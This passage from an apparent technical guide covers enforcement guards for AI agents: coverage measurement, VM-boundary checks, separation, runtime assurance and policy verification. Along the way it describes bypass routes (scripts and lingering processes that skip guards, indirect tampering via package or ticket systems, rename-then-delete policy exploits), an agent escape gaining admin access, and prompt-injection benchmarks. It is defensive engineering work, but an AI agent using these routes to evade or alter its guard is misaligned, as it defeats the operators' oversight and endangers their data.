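They then run a fixed workload of harmless test actions, with at least one for every route, and compare the two records. Suppose the company uses 50 actions, each changing its own marked row in a copy of the production database. All 50 changes appear in the independent record, but only 47 appear in the guard's log, so the guard covered 94% of the workload. The other three came from scripts the agent had run. This shows that scripts can skip the guard, which is more useful to know than the percentage. Coverage in service may be quite different because the company chose the mix of test actions, and the effect on the overall failure rate depends on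 how often prohibited attempts take the uncovered route.

The independent record also needs checking. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a case study of combined defences, uses a separate observer to record the effects of tools inside a sandbox and of requests the harness makes itself. It warns that a sandbox does not necessarily log every event. An assessor can confirm that all 50 test changes appear in the independent record before relying on it to reveal other changes.

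### guardscope: 15 routes and eight placements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) turned this kind of comparison into a software tool. They believe nobody had previously measured the coverage of deployed guards against the kernel's record.

They identified 15 routes by studying how real harnesses carry out actions and discussing the list with two AI models. Each side proposed routes and reviewed the other's. This is a reasonable way to find omissions, but some may remain. They also identified eight placements for a guard, from no guard to one in the kernel.

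They worked out which of three verdicts should apply to each pair of route and placement. An action is *checked* if it crosses a point where the guard can apply the policy. It is *prevented* if something outside the policy blocks it, such as a network filter that stops all direct connections. If neither happens, the verdict is *bypassed*. Some verdicts depend on how a company has set up its system.

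These are the predictions for five of the placements. A gateway here is a server that passes requests from the harness to tools over a network.

| Where the guard sits | Routes always checked | Routes where the result depends on the set-up | What the guard can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | 1 | 3 | Full contents of the tool requests that pass through it |
| Gateway that also handles local tools, with direct network connections blocked | 3 | 4 | The same |
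| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 1 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 1 | Argument values |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Five of the 15 routes bypass every placement outside the kernel. They include file and network operations that the harness performs directly, and processes that keep running after the tool call ends. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use one of the narrower placements, and gateways are the largest group.

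They conclude that combining guards outside the kernel gives more information about each action but no extra coverage. That is true for those five routes, but not in general. By their own analysis, in some set-ups a gateway can check two further routes that the harness's permission system never checks. Blocking direct network connections also stops a class of actions that the permission system would allow.

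### What happened when they measured

To test the predictions, Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 actions under each placement. The actions cover only four of the 15 routes. Seven are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start programs, connect directly to the network or access credentials. The tool replays the same actions through a real harness without a language model, so every run is the same.

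A kernel sensor records what took place, and none of the tested components can change the sensor. guardscope checks the guard's log entries against this record. If the guard logs a refusal, guardscope looks for traces of the action in the kernel's record and reports any refusal that failed to stop the action. Without the sensor, guardscope labels the results as unverified.

Before each measurement, guardscope tests whether the guard is ready by attempting one action that the policy must forbid. It starts measuring only when the guard refuses the action and the refusal appears in the collected log. A guard may have started without yet being able to enforce anything, and if guardscope measured too early, actions that the guard would normally check would appear to bypass it.

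The software company could run the same test on the live system by sending a forbidden test command after each policy update. It would then learn within minutes whether the update had left the guard allowing everything.

The measured results matched the predictions for the tool calls and other actions in most placements. Together, the harness's permission system and a gateway checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

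The kernel-level guard checked fewer actions than its placement suggests. Toyoda and colleagues used *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) as the guard. It checked and allowed six actions, checked and refused one, and did not check the other eight, which were all seven tool calls and one direct network action that falls into a documented gap. A guard in the kernel receives only the events for which its developers have installed a hook, a point at which the kernel passes an event to the guard. The 13 routes are therefore an upper limit for this placement, and a real product can cover far fewer. Zheng and colleagues promise only that ActPlane checks every event delivered to a configured hook.

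The two runs failed on mostly different actions. If their results simply combined, at least one guard would have checked 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining guards at different layers, but their eight placements did not include this combination.

These measurements did not cover the other 11 routes, so the verdicts for those routes, including every one that depends on the set-up, rest on analysis alone. An action also counts as checked even if the guard decides wrongly, so a guard that allowed everything could have perfect coverage. The single refusal in the kernel-level run shows that ActPlane can stop an action, but not that it would stop the right ones or withstand an attacker. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the researchers tried. An operating-system update could therefore remove the guard's coverage altogether, and a company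 should repeat the measurement after each one.

### Seeing more actions but understanding them less

A kernel-level guard covers a wide range of actions but has little context for them. Suppose the coding agent sends a command to the production database. A guard in the harness can read the command and check whether an engineer approved it. A guard in the kernel receives an event showing that some process opened a connection to the database's address. It can block the connection, but it can't tell whether the command runs a sales report or deletes a table. Its log may also include processes unrelated to the agent. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, found the same division among existing products. Those that trace the application can't record what happens outside its process, while those that record operating-system events lack the context to separate harmless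 actions from malicious ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested how much the wider coverage helps. They took 38 rules from real coding projects, such as a rule to run the tests before committing code, and had an AI agent produce 190 sessions, of which 114 broke a rule. The agent broke some rules directly, with an ordinary tool call, and others indirectly, through a script or a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three guards that examined only tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. The systems performed about equally well on the direct violations, but the tool-call guards caught almost none of the indirect ones. Zheng and colleagues designed the test around indirect violations, so the gap would probably be smaller in a workload where agents rarely act indirectly.

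A guard working at this level can enforce a rule only after it has been translated into concrete commands and file paths. When Zheng and colleagues studied instruction files from 64 projects, 74% of the rules with observable effects needed information from the project or the current task before they could be translated. ActPlane uses a language model to write the translations, and overly broad ones caused 17 of its 18 false blocks. When ActPlane gave the agent a reason for the refusal, the agent went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it received only a generic error. *Tether* (2026) tries to recover some of the meaning lost at this level by inferring the agent's actions from operating-system events and applying verified rules to them.

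### Kairos: a check at the edge of an isolated environment

A company can limit the ways out of a system instead of tracing every route inside it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which examines the controls in agent software, compares two ways of making tools go through a guard. Developers can connect each tool to the guard by hand, but a tool they forget still works normally, so nobody notices that it bypasses the guard. Alternatively, the operating system can block every network route except the one through the guard, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to connect to the outside. This covers only effects that travel over the network, so files and communication within the machine need their own restrictions.

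In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the whole agent by putting the harness, the tools and anything the agent writes inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Only three channels lead out: one for files in the project's working directory, one for network traffic and one for the user's terminal. The guard, Kairos, runs outside the virtual machine and handles all three. A tool call and a script that have the same effect reach it as the same file or network operation, so it doesn't matter which one the agent used.

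Kairos loses the same context as a kernel-level guard, and partly compensates by delaying some decisions. A fixed policy refuses some effects, releases others and defers those it cannot settle. Kairos applies a deferred file change to a copy that only the agent can use. It can also hold a network request and give the agent a placeholder reply, unless the agent needs the real answer to continue. A second language model or a person later decides whether to release the deferred effects, but cannot overturn the policy's refusals.

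In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an agent follows an online guide and installs a small program that runs whenever the agent commits code. Installing such a program is often legitimate, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent carry on. When the agent commits its code, the program tries to send a private key to a stranger. The policy blocks the request, and with this evidence the second model discards the program.

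The Kairos paper states three guarantees that hold however the agent behaves. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through Kairos, no effect becomes irreversible before Kairos releases it, and no refused effect ever becomes visible outside. The guarantees do not cover whether Kairos releases only the right effects, which the paper measures separately. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with Kairos, compared with 82.7% without it. When Kairos instead refused every deferred effect, the agent completed only 42.7%.

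These results are evidence about Kairos's decisions, not about whether every action reaches it. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so there was no boundary for effects to cross. An adapter turned each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos and supplied the tool's name and arguments, which Kairos would not receive in real use. Hempel and colleagues did time the real mechanism, which added about two milliseconds per file operation and slightly more than one millisecond per network request.

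The guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that nothing can escape from the virtual machine, so the three channels are the only ways out. The second is that the company running the language model does not collude with an attacker. The model usually runs on that company's computers, so Kairos logs the traffic to it and lets it through. A user can remove this assumption by running the model inside the virtual machine. The third is that the host computer and Kairos are trustworthy and work correctly.

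The first assumption needs particular care where the agent relies on shared services. In the July escape at OpenAI, a guard at this boundary could have checked the agents' requests to the package service. But the service's own connections to the internet started outside the boundary, so they would not have passed through the guard. The harness can create a similar gap. If the software company ran the harness outside the virtual machine with the production credential, the harness's database commands would never cross the boundary, and Kairos could not check them. The company would have to move the harness inside or put another guard between it and the database.

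## Keeping the guard separate from the system it constrains

A guard that checks every action still gives little protection if the agent can change it. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof. An assessor can test this by asking whether the agent, or anything it can write to, could change the guard's code, policy, inputs, credentials or logs, or stop the guard from running.

Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "anything it can write to", because the agent may be able to change the guard indirectly. Suppose the coding agent has no access to the guard's files, but the guard uses a small library to parse database commands, and a build machine fetches that library from the package service every night. An agent that takes over the package service can change the guard's code by the next day. Or suppose the identity service reads approvals from the company's ticket system.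 If the agent can edit tickets, it can approve its own changes. The assessor has to trace each of these dependencies back from the guard to something the agent cannot influence.

The agent has to write one of the guard's inputs, the proposed command, so the guard should treat that input as hostile. The agent should not be able to write any of the guard's other inputs.

### Four degrees of separation

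The weakest arrangement is to put the policy in the model's prompt and have the model check its own compliance. This takes almost no work to set up, but a hidden instruction that misleads the model also misleads the check.

A guard can instead run as ordinary code in the same process as the harness, which makes the two parts of one running program with shared memory. This also adds little overhead, and text alone can't change the guard's rules. However, other code in the process can. In Python, for example, a plug-in can replace the guard's checking function with one that allows everything. This arrangement may be good enough for the airline agent, which can't run code, but not for an agent that writes plug-ins.

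Running the guard as a separate process under its own user account protects it from the agent's programs, because the operating system stops them from altering the guard's memory and files. The account must be separate because a program can usually stop other programs that run under the same account. The drawbacks are that the two processes need an interface and that the guard no longer has access to the harness's information unless the harness passes it on.

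The production credential should move to the guard at the same time, because a command that skips the guard still works if the harness keeps the credential. Once only the guard holds it, the database refuses a script that connects directly, since the script has no credential. A path around the guard, failure H in the fault tree, would then no longer be enough on its own to cause the harm.

Putting the guard on a separate machine with a separate administrator protects it even when the agent takes over its own machine completely. The separate administrator matters as much as the separate machine. In the July escape, OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems, and a second machine under the same administrator would have been little protection. The added network delay is rarely the main drawback. An extra 20 milliseconds on each of the coding agent's 10,000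 daily calls adds up to 200 seconds a day. The company also has to pay for a second team, accept slower changes, and plan for a network failure that cuts the agent off from the guard.

The coding agent runs arbitrary scripts, so its guard needs to run at least in a separate process and under a separate account. A company that wants to promise customers that their production data is safe also has good reason to pay for a separate machine for the guard.

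### Separation kernels and MILS

Separate machines are not always practical. For example, every extra computer in an aircraft adds weight. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) looked for a way to get the same protection on one processor. Existing security kernels enforced a whole organisation's policy for many users at once and had become too large and complex to verify.

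Rushby proposed designing a secure system as if it were a set of separate machines joined by a few known cables. Some of the machines would perform trusted functions, such as checking what passes between the others. A separation kernel then runs these components on one processor, with each behaving as if it had its own machine. Rushby wrote that policy enforcement is not the kernel's role. The kernel only has to keep the components apart and carry messages along the permitted connections, so it can be small. The guard is one of the components, and engineers can verify it separately.

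Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) is an approach to building whole systems this way. D-MILS's *Introduction to MILS* describes how designers begin by dividing a system into simple components with one purpose each, and allow only the interactions that are necessary. They draw the result as boxes and arrows. For the coding agent's database commands, the arrows might be:

- harness → guard → database, with results returning the same way
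- policy store → guard
- identity service → guard
- guard → log

If the separation works, no arrow in the diagram leads from the harness to the policy store, and the agent cannot reach the store. The assessor can then concentrate on the arrows that do exist, such as the one from the harness to the guard, where a malformed command might exploit a bug in the guard's parser. The assessor also has to look for connections missing from the diagram, such as the nightly one from the package service to the guard's code.

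MILS appeals to assessors because its assurance is compositional, meaning that the case for the whole system follows from evidence about each component and how the components fit together. *Separation and Integration in MILS* (Rushby, 2021), written in 2007 and 2008, calls this a radical innovation for a property such as security. A company can use the method without buying a separation kernel. Virtual machines and network rules can enforce the same permitted connections between components, though they usually rely on far more code.

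### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple one in reserve

Separation protects the guard from the agent, but the guard also needs a safe alternative when it rejects an action. Control engineers have a well-developed solution, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

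*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter any. A simple check then determines whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

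Sha's aviation example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller runs sophisticated software, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions where the secondary one can fly it stably. Sha again requires separation, so faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software connecting the two. The simple component must also run on time and work correctly despite the faults its designers planned for.

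Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

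#### When to switch

The main design problem is deciding when the backup controller should take over. A state is safe only if the backup controller can still prevent the harm from that state. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching a wall, where the backup controller is the brakes. At two feet from the wall and 100 miles per hour, the car has broken no rule yet, but it can't stop in time, so checking whether it has hit anything is not enough.

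Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, or 400/16 = 25 metres. Every tenth of a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. The main controller proposes an action, such as continuing at the same speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be a tenth of a second later.
3. It checks whether the car could still stop from there.
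4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the monitor discards it and the safe controller brakes.

When the car is 28 metres from the wall, the proposed step would take it to 26 metres. That is more than the 25 metres it needs to stop, so the car continues. At 26 metres, the next step would take it to 24, so the monitor rejects the step and the car brakes at once, stopping one metre from the wall. A monitor that only checked whether the next step would hit the wall would not have triggered braking until the car was two metres away.

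A short proof shows that this works. If the car starts where it can stop before the wall, and the monitor permits only moves to other places where it can do so, the car can always brake in time. The proof assumes nothing about the main controller, so it holds even if the controller steers toward the wall. Engineers can therefore replace the main controller without verifying the monitor again.

But the proof assumes that the monitor's figures are right, and on ice the car would need much more than 25 metres. Engineers therefore add a margin. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate it from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the time between checks. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the switching rule is limited by how well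 engineers can describe the states from which the safe controller can recover. If they overestimate this set of states, the switch may come too late, and if they underestimate it, the safe controller takes over unnecessarily.

For complex systems, working out the region in advance may be impractical. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the proposed next state and accept the action only if the simulation ends safely. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that with such checks, even the backup controller need not be verified in advance. If that controller fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed.

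The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that avoids the ground.

Auto GCAS is not fully separate from the pilot it constrains, because the pilot can switch it off. Its designers put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The off switch helped pilots trust the system. Giving pilots this control is reasonable because they normally want to avoid the ground as much as the designers do. An AI agent should never have such a switch, though the engineers responsible for the agent may need one.

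### Where the analogy with an AI agent fails

A car can brake and an aircraft can pull up, but many agent tasks have no simple action that is always safe. Refusing works for a single database command, but it can cause harm partway through a series. If the coding agent is moving customer records to a new table and the guard refuses the third of five commands, the refusal could leave half the records in each table, and the live website might be unable to read either.

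Designers can give some tasks a safe controller. For example, many databases support transactions, which undo a group of changes unless all of them succeed. If the agent has to move all the records in one transaction, the guard can refuse any step and the database returns to its earlier state. The records have not moved, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Simplex does not require the safe controller to do everything the advanced one can.

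Other effects cannot be undone. No backup controller can retrieve a customer list once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. For such effects, the guard has to decide before the effect occurs, or hold it back as Kairos does.

The switching condition is also harder to calculate. The monitor can use physics to predict where the car will be in a tenth of a second, but a guard usually can't predict everything a script will do. A guard that checks each call against a list of forbidden actions is like the monitor that only checks for an immediate collision. For example, the policy might permit the agent to delete old backups and to run an approved change to the customer table. If the agent does both and the change goes wrong, the company can't recover the data.

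Engineers can still borrow the principle that a way to recover must always remain. The guard could allow a risky change only while a recent backup exists where the agent cannot delete it and someone has tested restoring from it. This would let the company recover from one important kind of mistake, though it wouldn't give the guard a general safe controller.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance also adds components that can fail and gives attackers more to target. They advise against it when a simple controller could do the whole job. Similarly, if a fixed script can produce the weekly sales report, the company doesn't need an agent and a guard.

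### Who may change the guard

Running the guard and the agent on separate machines protects little if one person, or anyone with one stolen password, can change both. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that a protection mechanism should, where feasible, need two keys held by different people. The software company could let any engineer propose a change to the policy but require approval from someone on another team. Neither person should be able to deploy the change alone, and the agent's own account should not be able to approve anything.

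A policy change that gives the agent more freedom can let harm through, while one that takes freedom away mostly risks false blocks. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an existing guard called Progent that applies verified restrictions automatically but requires approval for any expansion. The company could copy this rule if it had a reliable way to decide which changes are restrictions. For example, deleting a prohibition from the policy gives the agent more freedom, even though deleting a line looks like a restriction.

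The approver also has to see the real change. If the approver reads only the agent's summary, such as "tidy up the database rules", the agent controls the information on which the approval is based. In Zhang's design, an approval applies to the exact arguments of an action, and the runtime checks the approval again before the action runs.

These arrangements become more important when the AI writes the code. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its AI model, Claude, had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That figure covers all the merged code, so it does not show how much of any guard Claude wrote. But if AI writes most of a company's software, it will probably write part of the guard too unless someone decides otherwise.

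If the same model writes the guard and later acts as the agent, it might misread an ambiguous rule the same way both times. The guard would then miss the actions the agent is most likely to attempt. A poisoned document might also cause the model to leave a gap in the guard's code for an attacker to use later. If another copy of the same model reviews the code and writes the tests, it may overlook the same problems.

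None of this proves that AI-written guards are worse than those written by people, who also misread rules and leave gaps. The company can use an AI agent's code as long as the agent doesn't decide whether that code goes into the guard. The agent could propose changes without having permission to merge them. An engineer who did not ask for the change would read every line, and someone would write tests based on the policy rather than the code. A machine that the agent cannot write to would then build the guard from the approved version. This process is manageable for a small guard but much harder for a large one.

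### Agent libOS: an inventory of what must be trusted

Agent libOS is a guard and a runtime, the software layer in which agents run. The agents it runs can acquire new skills, write their own tools and start further agents. Its main principle is that an agent may change what it can request, but not what it has permission to affect. Zhang acknowledges that generative AI tools assisted with the code, and says he reviewed and revised the material and is responsible for the result.

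Zhang lists the trusted computing base in unusual detail, which makes the paper a useful model for an assessor. The table applies the separation test to it. The "host" is the trusted program that sets up the runtime.

| What the agent might change | Protection in Agent libOS | What that protection relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's code | Tools the agent writes run in a separate process and reach the runtime through one checked entry point | Python, the operating system and every module the host loads |
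| The policy | An agent can pass on its permissions or narrow them, but not widen them | Whoever configures the host and grants permissions |
| The guard's inputs | The runtime labels sensitive and untrustworthy data, and the host decides which recipients to trust | The labelling code and the person who answers approval requests |
| Credentials | The host fixes the credentials and addresses, and the model can only choose among registered names | The external services and programs the host registers |
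| Logs | The runtime's interface adds to the audit history and does not rewrite it | The storage system and anyone with direct access to the database |
| Whether the guard keeps running | Budgets limit calls, processor time and memory | The code that enforces the budgets and the operating system |

The right-hand column is much longer than a diagram of the guard would show. It includes people, since the operator who approves a request and a database administrator who could alter the evidence are both part of the trusted computing base. Adding a convenience feature can make it longer still. If the company turns on the graphical control panel, the panel and all the software packages it depends on must also be trusted, because they can reach the operator's controls.

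Zhang's trusted computing base excludes model output, the agent's own tools, downloaded skills, the contents of code repositories and replies from remote services. The runtime may use all of these but must not rely on any of them to enforce the policy.

The first row is the weakest. The guard runs in an ordinary Python process, and Zhang says it is not a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel. For example, Agent libOS restricts the version-control program Git to a set of checked operations, but if the policy separately allows the agent to run an interpreter, a script can call Git directly with all the host user's permissions. The coding agent runs scripts all day, so the software company would have this problem immediately. Zhang advises running such programs in containers or small virtual machines where a deployment needs stronger isolation.

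In Zhang's tests, the runtime carried out 119 effects from scripted plans for 33 tasks, and none was unauthorised. A simple wrapper around the tools let through 20 unauthorised effects out of 29. When Zhang turned off the rule that narrows a forked agent's permissions, one of 120 effects was unauthorised. These results support the protections for requests that pass through the runtime. They do not show that an agent's code could never break out and alter the runtime, and Zhang puts direct bypasses of the host outside the threat model.

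The software company can make the same list for the harm it wants to prevent. The list now includes the harness, which holds the production credential. The company can take the harness off the list by giving the credential only to the guard, provided that the guard gets approvals directly from the identity service and each approval names the exact command. A faulty harness could then lose commands or send the wrong ones, but it could not make an unauthorised change to production data unless the guard or something else on the list also failed.

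## Auditing and verifying the enforcement code and the policy

Once only the guard holds the production credential, whether the company keeps its promise to its customers depends mainly on the guard's decisions. In the example, the guard allows 1% of the prohibited commands it examines. To reduce that figure, the company needs to know what kinds of mistakes cause it.

When the coding agent sends a database command, the guard first translates it into terms that its rules can judge, such as "delete rows from the orders table, no approval". An engine then applies the policy to the translated action and returns a decision. The translation, the policy and the engine can each be wrong while the other two are right:

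- The command consists of two statements, and the translation records only the first, which is harmless.
- The policy forbids deleting rows but does not mention the command that empties a whole table.
- One rule allows the command and another forbids it. The prohibition should win, but the engine stops at the first rule that matches.

All three errors could lose the same records, but a better engine would prevent only the last. The engine is also the part a company is most likely to get ready-made. The company usually has to write the policy and at least some of the translation itself.

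### Techniques and the errors they miss

| Technique | What engineers do | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Someone who wrote neither the code nor the policy compares them with what the company wants | Missing or misunderstood requirements | Rare combinations of inputs |
| Static analysis | A program examines the code without running it | Known kinds of mistake, such as a number that grows too large for its storage | Sound code that enforces the wrong rule |
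| Structural coverage | A tool records which parts of the code the tests run | Code that no test has run | Checks that nobody wrote, and values that nobody tried |
| Property-based testing and fuzzing | A program generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds, or just that nothing crashes | Strange inputs that people would not think of | Inputs that the generator rarely or never produces |
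| Differential testing | A program gives the same inputs to two implementations and compares the results | Disagreements between them | Mistakes that both share |
| Formal proof | Engineers show that a property holds for every possible input, and a program checks each step | Any violation of that property in the model | Properties that nobody stated, and anything outside the model |

DO-178C, the avionics software standard, has some of the strictest rules on structural coverage and sets its requirements according to how much harm a failure could do. Where a failure could be catastrophic, the tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means they show, for every condition in a decision, that changing that condition alone can change the outcome.

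Suppose the guard allows a command if it only reads data, or if an engineer has approved it and the maintenance window is open. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Only reads data | Approved | Window open | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Refuse |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the approval, tests 1 and 3 only in the window, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the command reads data. Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", so that either an approval or an open window is enough. A tester who tried only test 1 and a command that met none of the conditions would run every line of code and see two correct decisions. Test 2 exposes the mistake because the faulty guard allows a command it should block.

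MC/DC can't expose a condition that the programmer left out. If an approval is supposed to name the exact command but the code never checks the name, there is no condition to cover. DO-178C reduces this problem by requiring engineers to write tests from the requirements before measuring how much code those tests cover. Full coverage can also miss errors that occur only at particular values. The Therac-25's software skipped its position check whenever a one-byte counter returned to zero. Tests could have covered both outcomes of that decision, zero and not zero, without running the routine the 256 times in a row that it took for the counter to return to zero. A static analyser that looks for numeric overflow might have flagged the counter.

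Structural coverage is almost meaningless for a model-based guard. Nearly every input runs the same code, so one test can cover most of it, but the weights learned in training determine how the guard judges each input.

### Cedar: testing production code against a proved model

Amazon Web Services combined several of these techniques to build the engine for Cedar, a language for writing authorisation policies. Each rule in a Cedar policy permits or forbids a user to take an action on a resource under stated conditions. When an application sends a request to the engine, the engine allows it only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

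*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-part process. The team first wrote a simple model of the engine in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model runs like any other program, but it leaves out the optimisations and detailed error messages that users need. It has 1,673 lines, while the production code for the same components and a parser has 15,693 lines of Rust, a mainstream language. Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely, which is hard to do with Cedar's production code but much easier with the model.

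The team then proved seven properties of the model:

1. If any "forbid" rule applies, the engine refuses the request.
2. If no "permit" rule applies, the engine refuses the request.
3. If the engine allows a request, some "permit" rule applied.
4. The order of the rules makes no difference, and neither do duplicates.
5. To save time, the engine can select only the rules relevant to a request, and the decision stays the same.
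6. If a policy passes Cedar's validator, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as a reference to an attribute that does not exist.
7. Every function eventually finishes.

The first property rules out the engine error described earlier, where a permission overrides a prohibition. The sixth matters just as much, because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that forbids changes to tables whose "owner" is the finance team, but types "pwner". The rule causes an error every time, so the engine ignores it, and a broader "permit" rule can let the change through. The validator catches the typo beforehand by comparing policies with a description of the application's data. A company that skips the validator loses this protection, even if the engine works as designed.

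These proofs cover the model, but the application runs the Rust code, so the second part of the process is differential testing. The model and the Rust code receive the same inputs, and any disagreement reveals a bug in one of them. Every day, the team runs each set of tests for six hours on each supported version of Cedar, usually generating millions of policies, requests and data records. The team uses property-based tests for parts that have no model, such as the parser.

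The process had uncovered 25 bugs by the time of the paper:

| How the team found them | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and the proofs | 4 | On certain inputs, the validator never finished |
| Comparing authorisation decisions with the model | 6 | The production code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses, and the model did not |
| Comparing the validator with the model | 4 | The production validator rejected some valid policies |
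| Writing policies out as text and reading them back | 8 | The parser misread certain text patterns |
| Running policies that had passed the validator | 3 | The validator ignored part of certain names |

Many of these bugs were minor. In two cases the model and the production code used different names for the same function, and two other bugs caused the formatter to drop comments. Differences in how programs read addresses are more worrying. One program may read 010.0.0.5 as 10.0.0.5, while another treats the leading zero as marking an octal number and reads 8.0.0.5. If a rule permits only 10.0.0.5, and the guard and the network read the address differently, traffic could go to the wrong place. One of the six authorisation bugs was in the model itself, which rejected a valid way of writing an address. Differential testing shows that the two versions differ, but someone still has to work out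 which one is right.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generators almost never produced, three involved malformed text that the generators did not produce systematically, and three were in functions that the tests never called. The bug that kept the validator from finishing was one of the first three, and only the attempt to prove that the validator would finish exposed it. Another of those three could have been serious for a guard, because the production code wrongly implemented the operator that decides whether, for example, a user belongs to a group.

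Coverage figures can also mislead. One of the team's generators ran every line of the code it targeted, but many of its inputs tested only the error handling. In a typical run of another, 35.5% of the rules' conditions were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator that cut this share to 9.7% and so tested more of the complicated logic.

The remaining gap is that the team tests whether the production code agrees with the model but has not proved it. Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code directly, but the available tools could not yet handle it. They also rejected running code generated from the Lean model, because it would be hard to debug and maintain. Relying on testing is a reasonable compromise for a product that many companies use. But the random generators are least likely to produce rare inputs, and an attacker who can choose inputs may look for those.

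Cedar has changed since then, but the process is much the same. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, accepted Cedar as an early-stage project in October 2025. It still describes the engine in terms of proofs and differential testing. The larger technical change concerns the policies that people write in Cedar.

### Finding errors in the policy

An engine that has been proved correct will still enforce a bad policy. People make mistakes when they turn their intentions into rules, and so do language models. *AutoCedar* (2026) tested a model on 200 cases that each had a correct reference policy. When the model wrote the Cedar policy directly, the result was equivalent to the reference in 66.0% of cases. When a program checked each draft and returned any failures to the model for repair, the share rose to 89.0%, which left 22 of the 200 policies wrong.

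Tests and proofs can find such errors only if somebody has stated what the policy is supposed to achieve, and often nobody has. Of the 80 agent benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave no safety or security requirements and 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. A reviewer has to get a more precise statement from the company before the other techniques become useful.

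Cedar's developers designed the language so that a program can check some properties of a policy for every possible request at once. Suppose the software company tidies up its policy and wants to know whether the new version allows exactly what the old one did. An analysis tool turns both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. Any request it finds is a concrete example of the difference, and if no such request exists, the two versions are equivalent.

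The tool could itself be wrong, for instance by building the formulas incorrectly. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) presents a framework for proving that such tools give correct answers. Torlak used it to prove five analyses correct, assuming the solver works. The proofs revealed subtle bugs in how the formulas simplified expressions and handled errors. She also ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes in three, including rules that duplicated other rules or left them with no effect.

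Proofs on this scale take a lot of work. The framework took more than 650 hours, about three-quarters of them spent on proofs. Once it existed, the five analyses took about a day. New language features require more work. Adding dates and times took 26 working days in Cedar's formal model and another eight in Torlak's framework. A company with a small policy can benefit from this work by using Cedar, but it would struggle to repeat it for its own language.

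### A correctly enforced policy that is still wrong

Some policy errors appear only over a series of actions. Suppose the software company gives its coding agent these rules:

1. The agent may change or delete any table whose name begins with "test_".
2. The agent may rename any table that the website no longer uses, so that it can archive old data.
3. Any other change to a table needs an engineer's approval.

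Each rule looks sensible, but the agent can use rule 2 to rename last year's orders table from "orders_2025" to "test_orders_2025", and then use rule 1 to delete it. The company loses a year of orders that nobody had approved for deletion. Testers who check one command at a time would probably miss this, because the guard applies the rules correctly to each command.

To find the error, an engineer can try to prove an invariant, a statement that stays true whatever sequence of permitted actions the agent takes. In this case, the invariant is that no production record changes or disappears without approval. (A copy placed in a test table counts as test data.) It is true before the agent does anything, so the engineer has to show that no permitted action can make it false:

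- Renaming a table under rule 2 leaves its records intact.
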